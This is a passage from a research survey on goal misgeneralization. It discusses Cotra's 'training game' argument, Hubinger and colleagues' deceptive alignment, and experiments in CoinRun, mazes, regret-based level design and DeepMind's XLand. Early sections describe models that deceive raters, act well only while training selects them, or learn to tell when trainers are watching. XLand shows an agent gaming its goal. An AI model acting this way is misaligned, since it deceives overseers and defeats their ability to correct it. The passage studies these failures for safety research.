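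If the scoring has flaws, the second rule earns more reward. Suppose the trainer watches the ball-fetching robot on a monitor that makes orange look red. When an orange ball is nearer than the red one, a robot that follows the score brings the orange ball and gets its reward sooner. Bringing orange balls earns reward only when the trainer asks for red, whereas working out what the scorer will accept can earn reward under any goal. Training with many different scoring flaws may therefore favour this more general habit.

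Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) applies this argument to a much more capable system. Cotra imagines a company that trains a single model on a wide variety of tasks, mostly with human feedback, until it can do scientific research. Cotra assumes the model would understand its own training, including the blind spots of its human raters, who will sometimes score a pleasing falsehood higher than the truth. Since training favours whatever earns more reward, Cotra concludes that it would favour "playing the training game", or doing whatever the raters will score highly, even when the model knows they would object.

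Cotra considers more diverse training as a remedy and expects it to improve everyday behaviour without removing the incentive to play the training game. Honest obedience could at best earn as much reward as playing the training game, and only if the training set contained no situation in which the model could tell that dishonesty would earn more. If the two strategies tied, the learner's biases would determine which one develops. Cotra thinks the training game would still be more likely, but doesn't defend that view in the essay.

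*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) objects that an agent trained with reward need not come to value reward itself, because reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish builds routines for recognising rubbish, looking for it and putting it away. If the robot has never thought about the scorer, reward can't reinforce such thoughts, and the robot may never start having them. This objection is more convincing for an agent that begins with random weights than for a language model, which has been trained on text about reward and testing before its reinforcement learning starts. Cotra's argument can also hold for a model that doesn't want reward, because a model with some other long-term aim might play the training game to protect that aim.

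Agents with different motivations can also earn the same training score. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that a desire for reward, a collection of context-dependent habits and an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all produce behaviour that reinforcement learning favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions behind reward-seeking make several similar aims plausible as well. A perfect score therefore does not help distinguish an agent that pursues the score from one that obeys the goal it is given. The difference matters because agents that behave almost identically in training can behave very differently in deployment, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out.

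Trainers can respond by setting traps: they create situations where cheating seems likely to earn more reward, check the results carefully and penalise any agent that cheats. This should work on an agent too simple to recognise a trap, but Cotra expects a more capable model to learn to estimate whether the trainers are watching for a particular trick. Language-model agents that exploit faulty tests provide some direct evidence on this dispute.

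Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways an agent could acquire the right objective after very diverse training. It could *internalise* the objective, meaning that training builds it into the agent's own aims. Or it could learn about the objective from its input and have an aim that *points* to whatever it has learned. They call the second result corrigible alignment, and it is what developers who train on many goals hope for. A robot that has internalised "keep the floor clean" goes on cleaning regardless of what anyone says, while a corrigibly aligned robot does what it thinks the current instruction requires.

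Training may not determine what the pointer refers to, because in flawless training the words, the intention behind them and the scorer's verdict always agree. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a lamp that always comes on ten seconds after a button is pressed and can't be switched on any other way. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons behave identically. They also note that a pointing agent would pursue the training objective, which may not be what its programmers intended.

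*Risks from Learned Optimization* describes a third outcome, *deceptive alignment*, in which the agent understands the objective but serves it only as a means to some other end. The paper suggests that deception may arise more easily than an aim that points to the agent's model of the objective. The agent needs that model before its aim can point to it, but once it has the model, it can already behave perfectly for ulterior reasons. However, deception also requires that the agent's aim extend beyond the next weight update, and that the agent understand that training is selecting it and expect this selection to end.

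Hubinger and colleagues argue in part that far more wrong objectives than right ones fit any training set. In a discussion of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, one commenter objected to a similar counting argument, saying that such arguments are invalid unless they account for what neural networks tend to learn. Wrong objectives can be numerous and still unlikely, if networks rarely learn any of them. Hubinger and colleagues describe their analysis as speculative.

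### What competence across many goals proves

An agent that succeeds at enough different goals must have learned something accurate about its world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a precise version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules don't change, and that the agent can observe every state and reach it from any other. Each goal is a logical formula that describes a sequence of up to n steps and may include alternatives, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer". They define a general agent as one that achieves each goal with a probability at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

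The theorem says that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can recover the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. For example, it might offer a robot with a sticky door the choice between "open it at most 30 times in 50 tries" and "open it more than 30 times". A competent robot picks the likelier option, so changing the 30 and seeing where its choice switches gives an estimate of how often the door opens. For a transition that happens half the time, the choices of an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 51 reveal the probability to within about 0.11. With n = 5,001, the error falls to about 0.01. But Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only pursues goals achievable in a single step, even perfect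 performance reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

Agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the models recovered from them were still accurate on average. The original proof requires a fully observed environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to partially observed ones.

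An agent can predict how its environment changes without knowing what causes what. Richens and colleagues show that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in one environment. Suppose a switch in a house controls a warning light, and the two always change together. A robot can plan perfectly for every goal in that house without knowing which one controls the other, because it can treat them as a pair. It needs to know which controls which to keep planning well after someone replaces the bulb with one that doesn't work.

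The theorem also constrains residual preferences very little, because the definition of a general agent only requires success. When several behaviours are equally likely to achieve a goal, the agent may choose any of them, so the earlier agent that breaks every tie in favour of red balls could qualify with δ = 0. With δ = 0.1, a preference may even reduce the agent's success rate. If the best possible policy achieves a goal 90% of the time, the agent needs to achieve it only 81% of the time, and could lose the other nine percentage points through detours to look at red balls.

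## Small-scale experiments on agents that learn the wrong goal

The experiments below show which cue an agent learns to rely on when following any of several cues earns the same reward, and how much variety in training it takes to change that. The environments are small enough for researchers to control every cue and, in some cases, repeat the training hundreds of times. Most of the agents have one fixed goal and no goal input, so their behavior can't show whether an agent follows instructions.

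### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, using video games whose levels are generated by a program. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The agents trained on 100,000 levels, so memorising one route would not have worked, but the coin always lay at the far right, against a wall. When the experimenters put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged and jumped skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

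The experimenters next varied the share of training levels that had a randomly placed coin. A share of 2%, or 2,000 levels in a set of 100,000, was enough to make agents pursue the coin much more reliably, and larger shares helped further.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and varied how far the coin could move instead of how often it moved. An agent trained with coins placed throughout the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in the level. An agent trained with the coin fixed at the end scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it had touched misplaced coins only by accident.

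A similar change helped less in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese was placed at random, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large, possibly because moving the cheese a few squares rules out "go to the corner" but not "go to the upper right, then look for the cheese". In CoinRun, an agent that runs right passes near most coins anyway, so it may only need to learn to collect them on the way.

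In a third game, Keys and Chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, half of the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, because it had learned to treat keys as a goal rather than a means to the reward.

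One agent can contain two different proxies. The learning algorithm in these experiments trains an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow. In CoinRun, the critic gave high estimates near the end wall, and a coin's presence had no discernible effect on them. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's proxy, it would have stopped at the wall, but it walked through in all 114 trials.

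### Colour, shape and chance

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so the goal it had learned appeared to depend more on colour than on shape.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports a flaw in this test. The software shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, which made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The agent may often have chosen the gem because it couldn't see the line.

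They therefore built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their *random seed*, the number that determines a network's starting weights and, in these experiments, which levels it trains on. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others preferred the gem.

Computers store an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and the green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that this explains the agents' preferences, because agents that used the green grid went for the green line, while agents that used the red grid went for the yellow gem. A test on plain black backgrounds partly supports this. About half of the agents that showed a preference chose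 a green line over a red one, and this choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly an agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

The remaining variation is harder to explain. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on a red line against a black background, where only the red grid contains information about the target. They expected these agents to generalise correctly, but when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half chose the gem, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

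They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving competently, although all 512 had the same task and reward. A developer who thoroughly tests one trained agent therefore learns about that agent, but could get a different result by repeating the same training procedure.

### Proxies beyond position and colour

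Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization slightly more strictly than Langosco and colleagues do. They also require that the agent could do the intended task in the new situation after a little further tuning, which excludes agents that lack the skill. Their examples show that the misleading cue need not be a feature of any object.

In one grid world, an agent collects apples for reward, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training had never rewarded it for collecting shields, so the information needed to tell the two goals apart was available, but an agent that overvalued shields still did well within 25 steps. An agent trained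 on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

An agent can also cause the misleading change itself. Shah and colleagues let an agent learn continuously, with no separate test phase, in a world where trees grow back faster when more are standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop less.

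Two of the paper's cases come closer to agents that are told their goal. In one, the researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating an expression such as x + y − 3 by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. The model could handle expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it asked questions such as "What's 6?" before answering, even though the prompt had told it to give the value once all the variables were known. The pattern in the examples influenced the model more than the written instruction did. This is a failure of fidelity, although nobody had trained the model on this task with rewards.

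In the other case, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. During training, it sometimes had a partner that knew the right order, and it could always observe its own rewards. Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it despite repeated penalties and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. This agent wasn't designed to show goal misgeneralization, unlike those in the other examples. In effect, it had a different goal in each episode and could learn about that goal from its partner or its rewards. Because these two sources always agreed in training, varying the goal taught the agent to follow its partner but not to check whether the partner was right.

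Shah and colleagues propose more diverse training data as a natural remedy, and their CoinRun results support it. The developers of the spheres agent had likewise suggested training it with a wider range of partners. But Shah and colleagues doubt that anyone can anticipate all the relevant kinds of diversity before deployment. Developers often fail to do so even for image classifiers, and some features of the world, such as the absence of a pandemic, may stay fixed throughout training. They also caution that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples are weak evidence of how often goal misgeneralization happens in practice.

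### Letting an adversary choose the levels

If a few distinguishing situations are enough to correct an agent, a trainer could look for them automatically. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this using *regret*, the difference between the best score possible in a level and the score the agent gets. For a policy π in level θ, with expected return V, it is

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

Suppose a mouse always runs to the top left corner of its maze, where the cheese usually is. In one level out of 1,000 the cheese is elsewhere, and the mouse scores 0.1 when it could have scored 0.9. Its regret in that level is the difference, 0.8, but its average loss over all levels is only 0.0008, which may be too small for ordinary training to correct. A level designer that searches for high regret will find the rare level and repeat it until the mouse starts looking for the cheese.

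Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in the ideal case. If the agent can observe the whole level, a policy can pursue the true goal optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum therefore loses at most ε in any level, and at most ε on average in deployment, whatever mixture of those levels it meets.

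Training on the levels where the agent scores worst would work less well than training on those with the highest regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. The lowest-scoring levels can be mazes where walls surround the cheese, and the agent learns nothing from them. These mazes have zero regret because no policy could do better. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on the lowest-scoring levels, the agents didn't become competent on any level.

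Their main experiments used three grid worlds based on the earlier games. In one, the cheese usually lies in the top left corner of a maze. In another, it usually lies on a dish, and reaching a dish without cheese ends the episode. The third is a version of Keys and Chests. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with runs at zero for comparison. They compared three ways of choosing training levels:

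- *Domain randomization* draws levels at random from a fixed distribution.
- *Prioritized level replay* also draws levels at random, but stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them.
- *ACCEL* does the same and also makes small random edits to the stored levels, keeping the edited versions if their regret is high.

Estimating regret in a level requires knowing the best possible score. For their practical estimate, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the best score the agent had achieved in that level. For comparison, they also used a program that calculated the exact best score.

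With domain randomization, agents pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training, or about 1% in the game with the dish. These agents remained competent and scored well on the proxy goal, so lack of skill alone does not explain their failures. The regret-based methods usually increased the share of distinguishing levels, so they could start with fewer. In the game with the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three games at every share above zero, even one level in 100,000.

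The practical estimate failed badly in Keys and Chests. Chests are scarce in that game's distinguishing levels, so the agent is unlikely to achieve a high score there by chance. If its best past score in a level is low, its estimated regret is also low, and the designer passes over the levels that would correct it. ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in this game. Even where the methods worked overall, tests with the cheese in 122 different positions showed that some agents still failed at certain positions.

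The methods also depend on what the level designer can change. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls but couldn't move the cheese away from the corner, so distinguishing levels had to come from the original distribution. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese, ACCEL prevented the failure even if the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels. This didn't require anyone to identify the corner as a proxy, but someone did have to make the cheese's position adjustable. The reward must also be correct in the unusual levels that the search finds, which is harder to ensure outside a grid world.

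### Predicting preferences from training history

Adding levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy can correct an agent that learned the proxy, but it doesn't explain why an agent prefers one cue to another. Brown and Young tried to predict that preference from the agent's training history. Their training mazes contained objects in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Twelve agents trained on one object each, and 96 trained on one object and then another. The tests used 276 pairs of objects and added a fourth colour and two shapes that no agent had trained to reach.

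The object scores described earlier predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. Averaging these scores by feature showed that shape generally outweighed colour. Crosses had the most influence and black had the least, perhaps because the walls were also black.

This result seems to contradict the earlier preference for yellow gems over red lines, but neither finding supports a general rule about which feature an agent will follow. Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of that preference to colour grids, and Brown and Young attribute their result partly to the type of image-processing network they used.

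The order of training also affected the agents' preferences. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. If the two targets shared a feature, that feature mattered more to the agent and the new one mattered less. For example, an agent that trained on a red diamond before a red cross cared much less about crosses than an agent that trained only on the red cross.

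To explain these patterns, Brown and Young built a model called *latent policy gradients*. Each agent's network has 4.8 million adjustable weights, but the model represents the agent's preferences with ten numbers, written w.

1. Describe each object by a list φ with ten entries, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and 0 everywhere else.
2. Calculate the object's value to the agent, v = φ · Sw. The matrix S represents how quickly agents learn each feature and how much learning about one feature affects another.
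3. Convert values into choices. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). If there are two objects, a and b, the chances of reaching a, b or neither are in the ratio e^(v_a) : e^(v_b) : 1.
4. Simulate training by adjusting w in small steps to increase p + τh(p). Here h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half, and τ is a constant. This second term stops the value from growing without limit.
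5. If there is another training stage, start it from the w that the previous stage produced.

Brown and Young fitted S, τ and a starting value for w, 57 numbers in total, to the choices of 298 agents. These were the original 108 and another 190 that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

If the maze contains only the target, the simulated training stops when the target's value reaches 1/τ. The target's features share the increase between them. If w starts at zero, training on target φ gives any other object φ′ the value

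(1/τ) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ).

The matrix SSᵀ therefore measures similarity between objects. The table below shows the results of this calculation for three training histories, using the fitted SSᵀ, with each value given as a fraction of 1/τ.

| Training history | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond only | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
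| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

After training on a red cross alone, the shape has twice the value of the colour. After training on a red diamond, the colour has more value than the shape. Brown and Young's actual agent likewise preferred red things strongly and diamonds only weakly. An agent that has already trained on the red diamond gives the red cross a value of 0.42 before the second stage. The second stage therefore adds less value, and "cross" ends at 0.25 instead of 0.67. The value of "diamond" hardly changes, because the second stage gives the agent no reason to lower it. By this calculation, the agent would value a red diamond (1.17) above the red cross it trained on last (1.00).

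The model predicts choices well for such a simple one. Its prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for assuming that every outcome is equally likely. The lowest possible error for any model that adds up the values of separate features was 0.125. A version based only on the last training stage did much worse, at 0.204, so earlier training mattered. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages had an error of 0.153, almost as low as the full model's. Order can matter a lot for particular pairs of targets, but it accounts for little of the overall variation.

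Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, used one type of network and studied only mazes. Because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can reverse an agent's preference, the averages over many agents are more trustworthy than any single agent's behaviour.

### What carries over to agents that are told their goal

Suppose CoinRun had a goal input, and the agent sometimes had to reach a crate in the middle of the level instead of the coin. It would have to read the input to know when to stop early. But if the coin was still always at the far right, the agent could respond to "coin" by running to the end, much as the ball-fetching robot responds to "red" by going to the door. Adding more targets wouldn't change this, but moving the coin in a small share of levels probably would. Similarly, adding more goals wouldn't reveal what the agent with the shields does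 after the monsters are gone if every episode ended too soon.

The lasting preferences that Brown and Young found are weaker evidence about goal-conditioned agents. They measured this effect in two-stage training, where the second stage's mazes contained only the new target, so an agent lost nothing by continuing to value the old one. A goal-conditioned agent that must walk past a diamond when asked for a cross would lose reward by stopping at the diamond. Training on varied goals in the same scenes should therefore weaken such preferences more than Brown and Young's second stage did, at least where they conflict with a request.

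The results also give a reason to doubt that training on varied targets leaves an agent without preferences. Agents trained on targets with a wider variety of colours and shapes went after more of the test objects. But these agents had no input telling them which object to ignore, so the result doesn't show what they would do with one.

The regret method carries over more directly. A trainer can treat the goal as part of the level, and the designer then searches for combinations of goal and scene in which the agent does badly. If the designer can reach every relevant combination and the reward is right in each, the same proof limits how much reward the agent can lose by misunderstanding its goal. In the CoinRun example, the search would favor levels where the agent is given the goal "coin" and runs past the coin. It would not target a habit that only breaks ties, because such a habit causes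 no regret.

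## XLand: agents trained on procedurally generated goals

XLand, which DeepMind published in 2021, was the first large test of agents with a goal input. Stooke and colleagues trained agents on hundreds of thousands of computer-generated games and gave them the goal as an input at every step. They then tested the agents on new goals and, in one experiment, changed the goal while the agent was pursuing the old one.

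### Worlds, predicates and rewards

An XLand world is a walled, three-dimensional landscape of floors and ramps at different heights. It contains up to three players and movable objects in three colours (black, purple and yellow) and four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid and slab). Players can carry objects, and each has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. The agent receives its goal, a small first-person image, and information about its own movement and whatever it is holding. It never sees the other players' goals.

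Goals consist of *predicates*, statements about the world that are true or false at any given moment. Each predicate uses one of four relations: near (within a metre), on (touching a floor), see and hold. XLand has 212 predicates, such as near(purple sphere, opponent), and goals can also include their negations. In the games that Stooke and colleagues used, a goal has up to three *options* joined by "or", and each option has up to three predicates joined by "and".

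At each step, the agent earns a reward of 1 if its goal is satisfied and 0 if it isn't. Let φ_ij(s) be 1 if predicate j of option i is true in state s, and 0 otherwise. The reward for goal g is then

r_g(s) = max over i of [min over j of φ_ij(s)].

The minimum is 1 only if every predicate in the option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is fully satisfied. One of the paper's example goals has two options: the agent holds a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or it is near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. The table shows this goal at three moments of a possible game.

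| Moment | First option | Second option | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stands empty-handed by the yellow sphere and sees an empty-handed opponent | min(0, 1) = 0 | min(1, 1, 1) = 1 | 1 |
| The opponent picks up the yellow sphere and stays close | min(0, 1) = 0 | min(1, 1, 0) = 0 | 0 |
| The agent picks up a purple sphere beside it | min(1, 1) = 1 | min(1, 1, 0) = 0 | 1 |

The agent earns most by satisfying its goal quickly and keeping it satisfied, which may mean changing its approach when another player interferes.

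### How varied the goals were

According to Stooke and colleagues, about 200 predicates can form more than 10¹⁸ different goals with three options of three predicates each. They sampled from a smaller space, though it was still much too large for any agent to cover. Each game, which consisted of one goal for each player, used at most six different predicates, and their generator made three of these by recolouring the objects in the other three. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, which combined about 700,000 games with 4,000 worlds.

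The problem is easier than the number of possible goals suggests, because every goal reuses the same 212 predicates. The input also encodes each object's colour and shape separately, so the network doesn't have to discover that a purple sphere and a purple cube have the same colour. In an online discussion also titled *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*, one commenter argued that the goal space was still narrow in a sense, because its language had only simple statements joined by "and", "or" and "not".

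Whether an agent learns to use its goal input depends more on how many goals are possible in one scene than on the total number of goals. By DeepMind's figures, each world appeared with at least 175 different games on average. Each test world contained 12 objects, one for each combination of colour and shape, so the objects present gave no hint of the goal. Stooke and colleagues matched test games with test worlds at random and generated training tasks in a similar way. The objects' starting positions varied at random from world to world, although the generator sometimes grouped objects of the same colour or shape together. A rule like "go to the door when the goal mentions red" would therefore have failed in most worlds.

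However, goals and worlds were not completely independent. Stooke and colleagues describe a procedure for altering a world so that everything a game involves is present and within reach. Where they applied it, a visible orange floor would have made a goal involving orange floors more likely. They also rejected tasks that were too easy or too hard for the agent, which ruled out some combinations of goals and worlds. But since many goals remained possible in each world, an agent that ignored its goal input would have done badly.

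### A network that keeps the goal out of its memory

The agent's network handles its goal with a *goal-attention module*, which works as follows.

1. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, processes the images. It doesn't receive the goal.
2. A separate network converts the goal into a list of numbers.
3. A predictor estimates from the memory which of the goal's predicates are currently true.
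4. The module uses the goal and these estimates to select relevant information from the memory. It does this once for the whole goal and once for each option, as if that option were the whole goal.
5. The network estimates the future reward for each of these versions and bases its action mainly on the version with the highest estimate.

The last step relies on the fact that satisfying any one option also satisfies the whole goal. If V*(g) is the best expected return for goal g, and g_i is its i-th option, then

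V*(g) ≥ max over i of V*(g_i).

In one episode, the agent could earn reward by putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or next to a yellow sphere, among other options. It was carrying the pyramid towards the floor when the sphere came into view. The network's estimate for the sphere option rose sharply, and the agent put the pyramid next to the sphere instead.

In *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, 1a3orn finds this switch much less impressive because DeepMind designed the network specifically to handle "or". The network can't accept a goal written as "(A or B) and (C or D)", although it can accept the same goal written out as four options. DeepMind's announcement describes the goal input as text, but the network receives a table of codes. In a comment under the post, 1a3orn agrees that the agent receives goals but denies that they are in language, since the module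 runs a separate copy of itself for each option.

1a3orn also objects to the predictor in step 3. During training, the network learns from the correct truth values of the goal's predicates as well as from reward, and a richer goal language might make it impossible to supply those truth values. These objections matter when judging the effect of goal variety, because the designers built in part of the agent's ability to use a goal and trained another part directly.

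### How the agents trained

Tasks drawn at random are mostly too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. Before training on a proposed task, the agent therefore plays it ten times, and so does a control policy that acts at random. The task has to pass three filters:

- The agent seldom gets a high score.
- The agent usually does better than the control policy by some margin.
- The control policy scores poorly.

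Several agents train at once, each with its own thresholds for these filters. Occasionally, a copy of a stronger agent replaces a weaker one, with small random changes to the thresholds. The filters don't test whether the agent needs its goal input, since a habit that earns reward under many goals could beat random behaviour. Comparing the agent with a skilled policy that couldn't observe the goal would have tested this more directly.

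Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents. From the second generation on, each new agent started with random weights and spent its first 4 billion steps partly imitating the best agent of the previous generation. Earlier agents served as the other players.

The first two generations had a different reward, |r_t − r_{t−1}|, which is 1 whenever the goal becomes satisfied or stops being satisfied. An agent with the goal "purple sphere on the orange floor" earned a reward each time it put the sphere there and each time it took it off. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that can't observe its score has reason to avoid changing anything, because any change might end a reward it is already getting. The alternative reward encouraged agents to explore.

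This changed the reward but apparently not the goal input. For two generations, the code for "purple sphere on the orange floor" in effect meant "keep putting the sphere on the floor and taking it off". Later agents trained with the ordinary reward, so they learned the code's ordinary meaning. An agent therefore learns what the code means only through training.

### Scores on new games

The test set combined 1,678 pairs of worlds and games with seven kinds of other player. Stooke and colleagues kept these games and worlds out of training, along with recoloured versions of the games. Since some games offer much more reward than others, they divided the agent's score in each game by the score of the best mixture of trained agents they had. A normalised score above 100% means the agent beat that mixture.

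The final agent earned some reward in 95% of test tasks, a measure called *participation*. It failed only on tasks that a human couldn't solve either, such as making an uncooperative player hold an object. But participation is a lenient measure, because one rewarded step out of 900 is enough. The second-generation agent had already reached 91%, although it had trained to satisfy its goals and then undo them.

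The normalised scores distinguish the two agents much better. At the 10th percentile, the second-generation agent scored 23% of the reference and the final agent scored 82%, so each did at least that well in nine games out of ten. The median score rose from 79% to 112%.

Stooke and colleagues also tested the training method with parts removed. Early on, agents trained with the full method reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. Without the filters or the reward for undoing goals, agents learned no meaningful behaviour, so a vast goal space alone was not enough to produce a capable agent. In a later experiment, removing the copying of stronger agents lowered the 10th-percentile score by about 20%. Also replacing the goal-attention module with a simpler design lowered it by about another 30%, while removing the filters reduced performance by about 65%.

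Two of the 42 extra hand-designed tasks form a small test of responsiveness and fidelity. The agent starts with a yellow cube on its left and a black one on its right, and has to choose a path from which it can no longer see either cube. The tasks differ only in which cube is the target, and the agent earned reward in both. However, the published list of tasks shows only whether the agent ever earned any reward, not how often it took the wrong path.

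An agent can follow only part of its goal. In another task, the agent earned reward for holding a sphere unless the opponent held one whose colour beat it, as in rock-paper-scissors. The opponent always went for the yellow sphere, which beats black. The fourth-generation agent tended to pick up any sphere, including the black one, as if its goal were just to hold a sphere. The fifth-generation agent stole the yellow sphere and kept it, which satisfied the full goal.

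### Changing the goal partway through an episode

In training, the goal never changed during an episode, so the agent had no need to keep reading it. Stooke and colleagues tested whether the agent would respond to a new goal partway through an episode.

They chose 500 tasks from the test set in which each goal was a single predicate, such as near(me, yellow pyramid), and made the episodes 50% longer. The agent had one goal for the first 450 steps, which weren't scored. They then replaced the goal and scored the agent on the new one for the remaining 900 steps. For comparison, they ran the same agent on the same games but reset its memory when the goal changed, as if an episode were just starting. The other players did nothing.

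On average, an agent that had spent a minute on the old goal scored almost the same on the new one as an agent with no memory of the old goal. This is evidence of fidelity as well as responsiveness. Only steps that satisfied the new goal counted, so an agent that responded to the new input by doing something irrelevant would have scored badly.

The robot models π0 and π0.5 were also trained with fixed instructions, but in the test with two bowls they ignored nearly every change of instruction made shortly after the arm started moving. There are several possible reasons for the difference. Stooke and colleagues suggest that their agent's network may be responsible, because its memory never receives the goal and the module therefore has to combine memory and goal afresh at each step. The robot models did not have this separation.

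Goals with several options may also have helped, because training on them would have given agents practice in switching targets, especially when opponents took the objects they needed. The agent with the black pyramid changed its destination halfway, although its goal stayed the same.

Finally, an agent's position is a weaker clue to its goal in XLand than in the robot demonstrations. Starting positions in XLand vary, so an agent may begin an episode beside a purple sphere when its goal is to reach a yellow pyramid. In the robot demonstrations, an arm approaching one bowl always had an instruction to fetch that bowl. If this explanation is right, pairing varied goals with varied scenes accounts for part of the result, but the experiment doesn't separate this explanation from the other two. Repeating the goal change on agents with the simpler network would show how much depends on the goal-attention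 module.

The test was also easier than most of XLand. With single-predicate goals, the agent didn't have to satisfy several conditions at once or choose between options, and the other players were inactive and couldn't compete with it. The timing may also have helped, because after 450 steps the agent had probably often reached its first goal, whereas π0 and π0.5 failed when the instruction changed during the approach.

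Another weakness of the comparison is that both scores come from the same trained agent. If the agent misunderstood a predicate, it would do so with or without its memory, and the two scores would still match. The agent in the earlier example, which always touched objects it only had to be near, would earn full reward in both runs.

An average score also doesn't show how the agent failed. If the agent had earned nothing in 10 of the 500 tasks, its average would have fallen by only about 2%, whether it had kept pursuing the old goal or wandered aimlessly. Pursuing the old goal would suggest that something other than the current input was steering the agent, while wandering might only reflect a lack of skill.

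### What the network represents

Stooke and colleagues also looked for information about the goal inside the network. They recorded its activity at 180,000 moments in test tasks and grouped similar patterns. They counted a fact as represented if they could use the groups to tell whether it was true with at least 80% accuracy, taking the average of the accuracy when it was true and the accuracy when it was false.

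The part of the network that encodes the goal represented whether the goal had one option or several. The memory represented how much time had passed and whether the agent was holding something. The network also represented whether the goal was satisfied. Its policy never received the reward as an input, so the network had to relate what was in the images to the goal.

When the goal was satisfied, the network also had the relevant predicates right. But the researchers found no representation of whether it had every predicate in the goal right, including those in options the agent wasn't pursuing. They concluded that the agent attends mainly to the option it is following. The goal input therefore seems to influence which facts the agent tracks as well as where it goes.

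This evidence is weaker than the test with the changed goal. The researchers had trained the network to predict the goal's predicates, so finding information about them there is not very surprising. A network can also contain information that does not affect what the agent does, as with the instructions in π0 and π0.5.

The analysis also cannot show whether the agent pursues its stated goal or its reward, because in XLand the goal formula is also the reward function, and any state that satisfies one satisfies the other. In one task, the agent earned reward whenever a purple sphere was neither touching the bottom floor nor being held by the agent. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning reward while it fell. This satisfied the goal as written, though a person might call it cheating.

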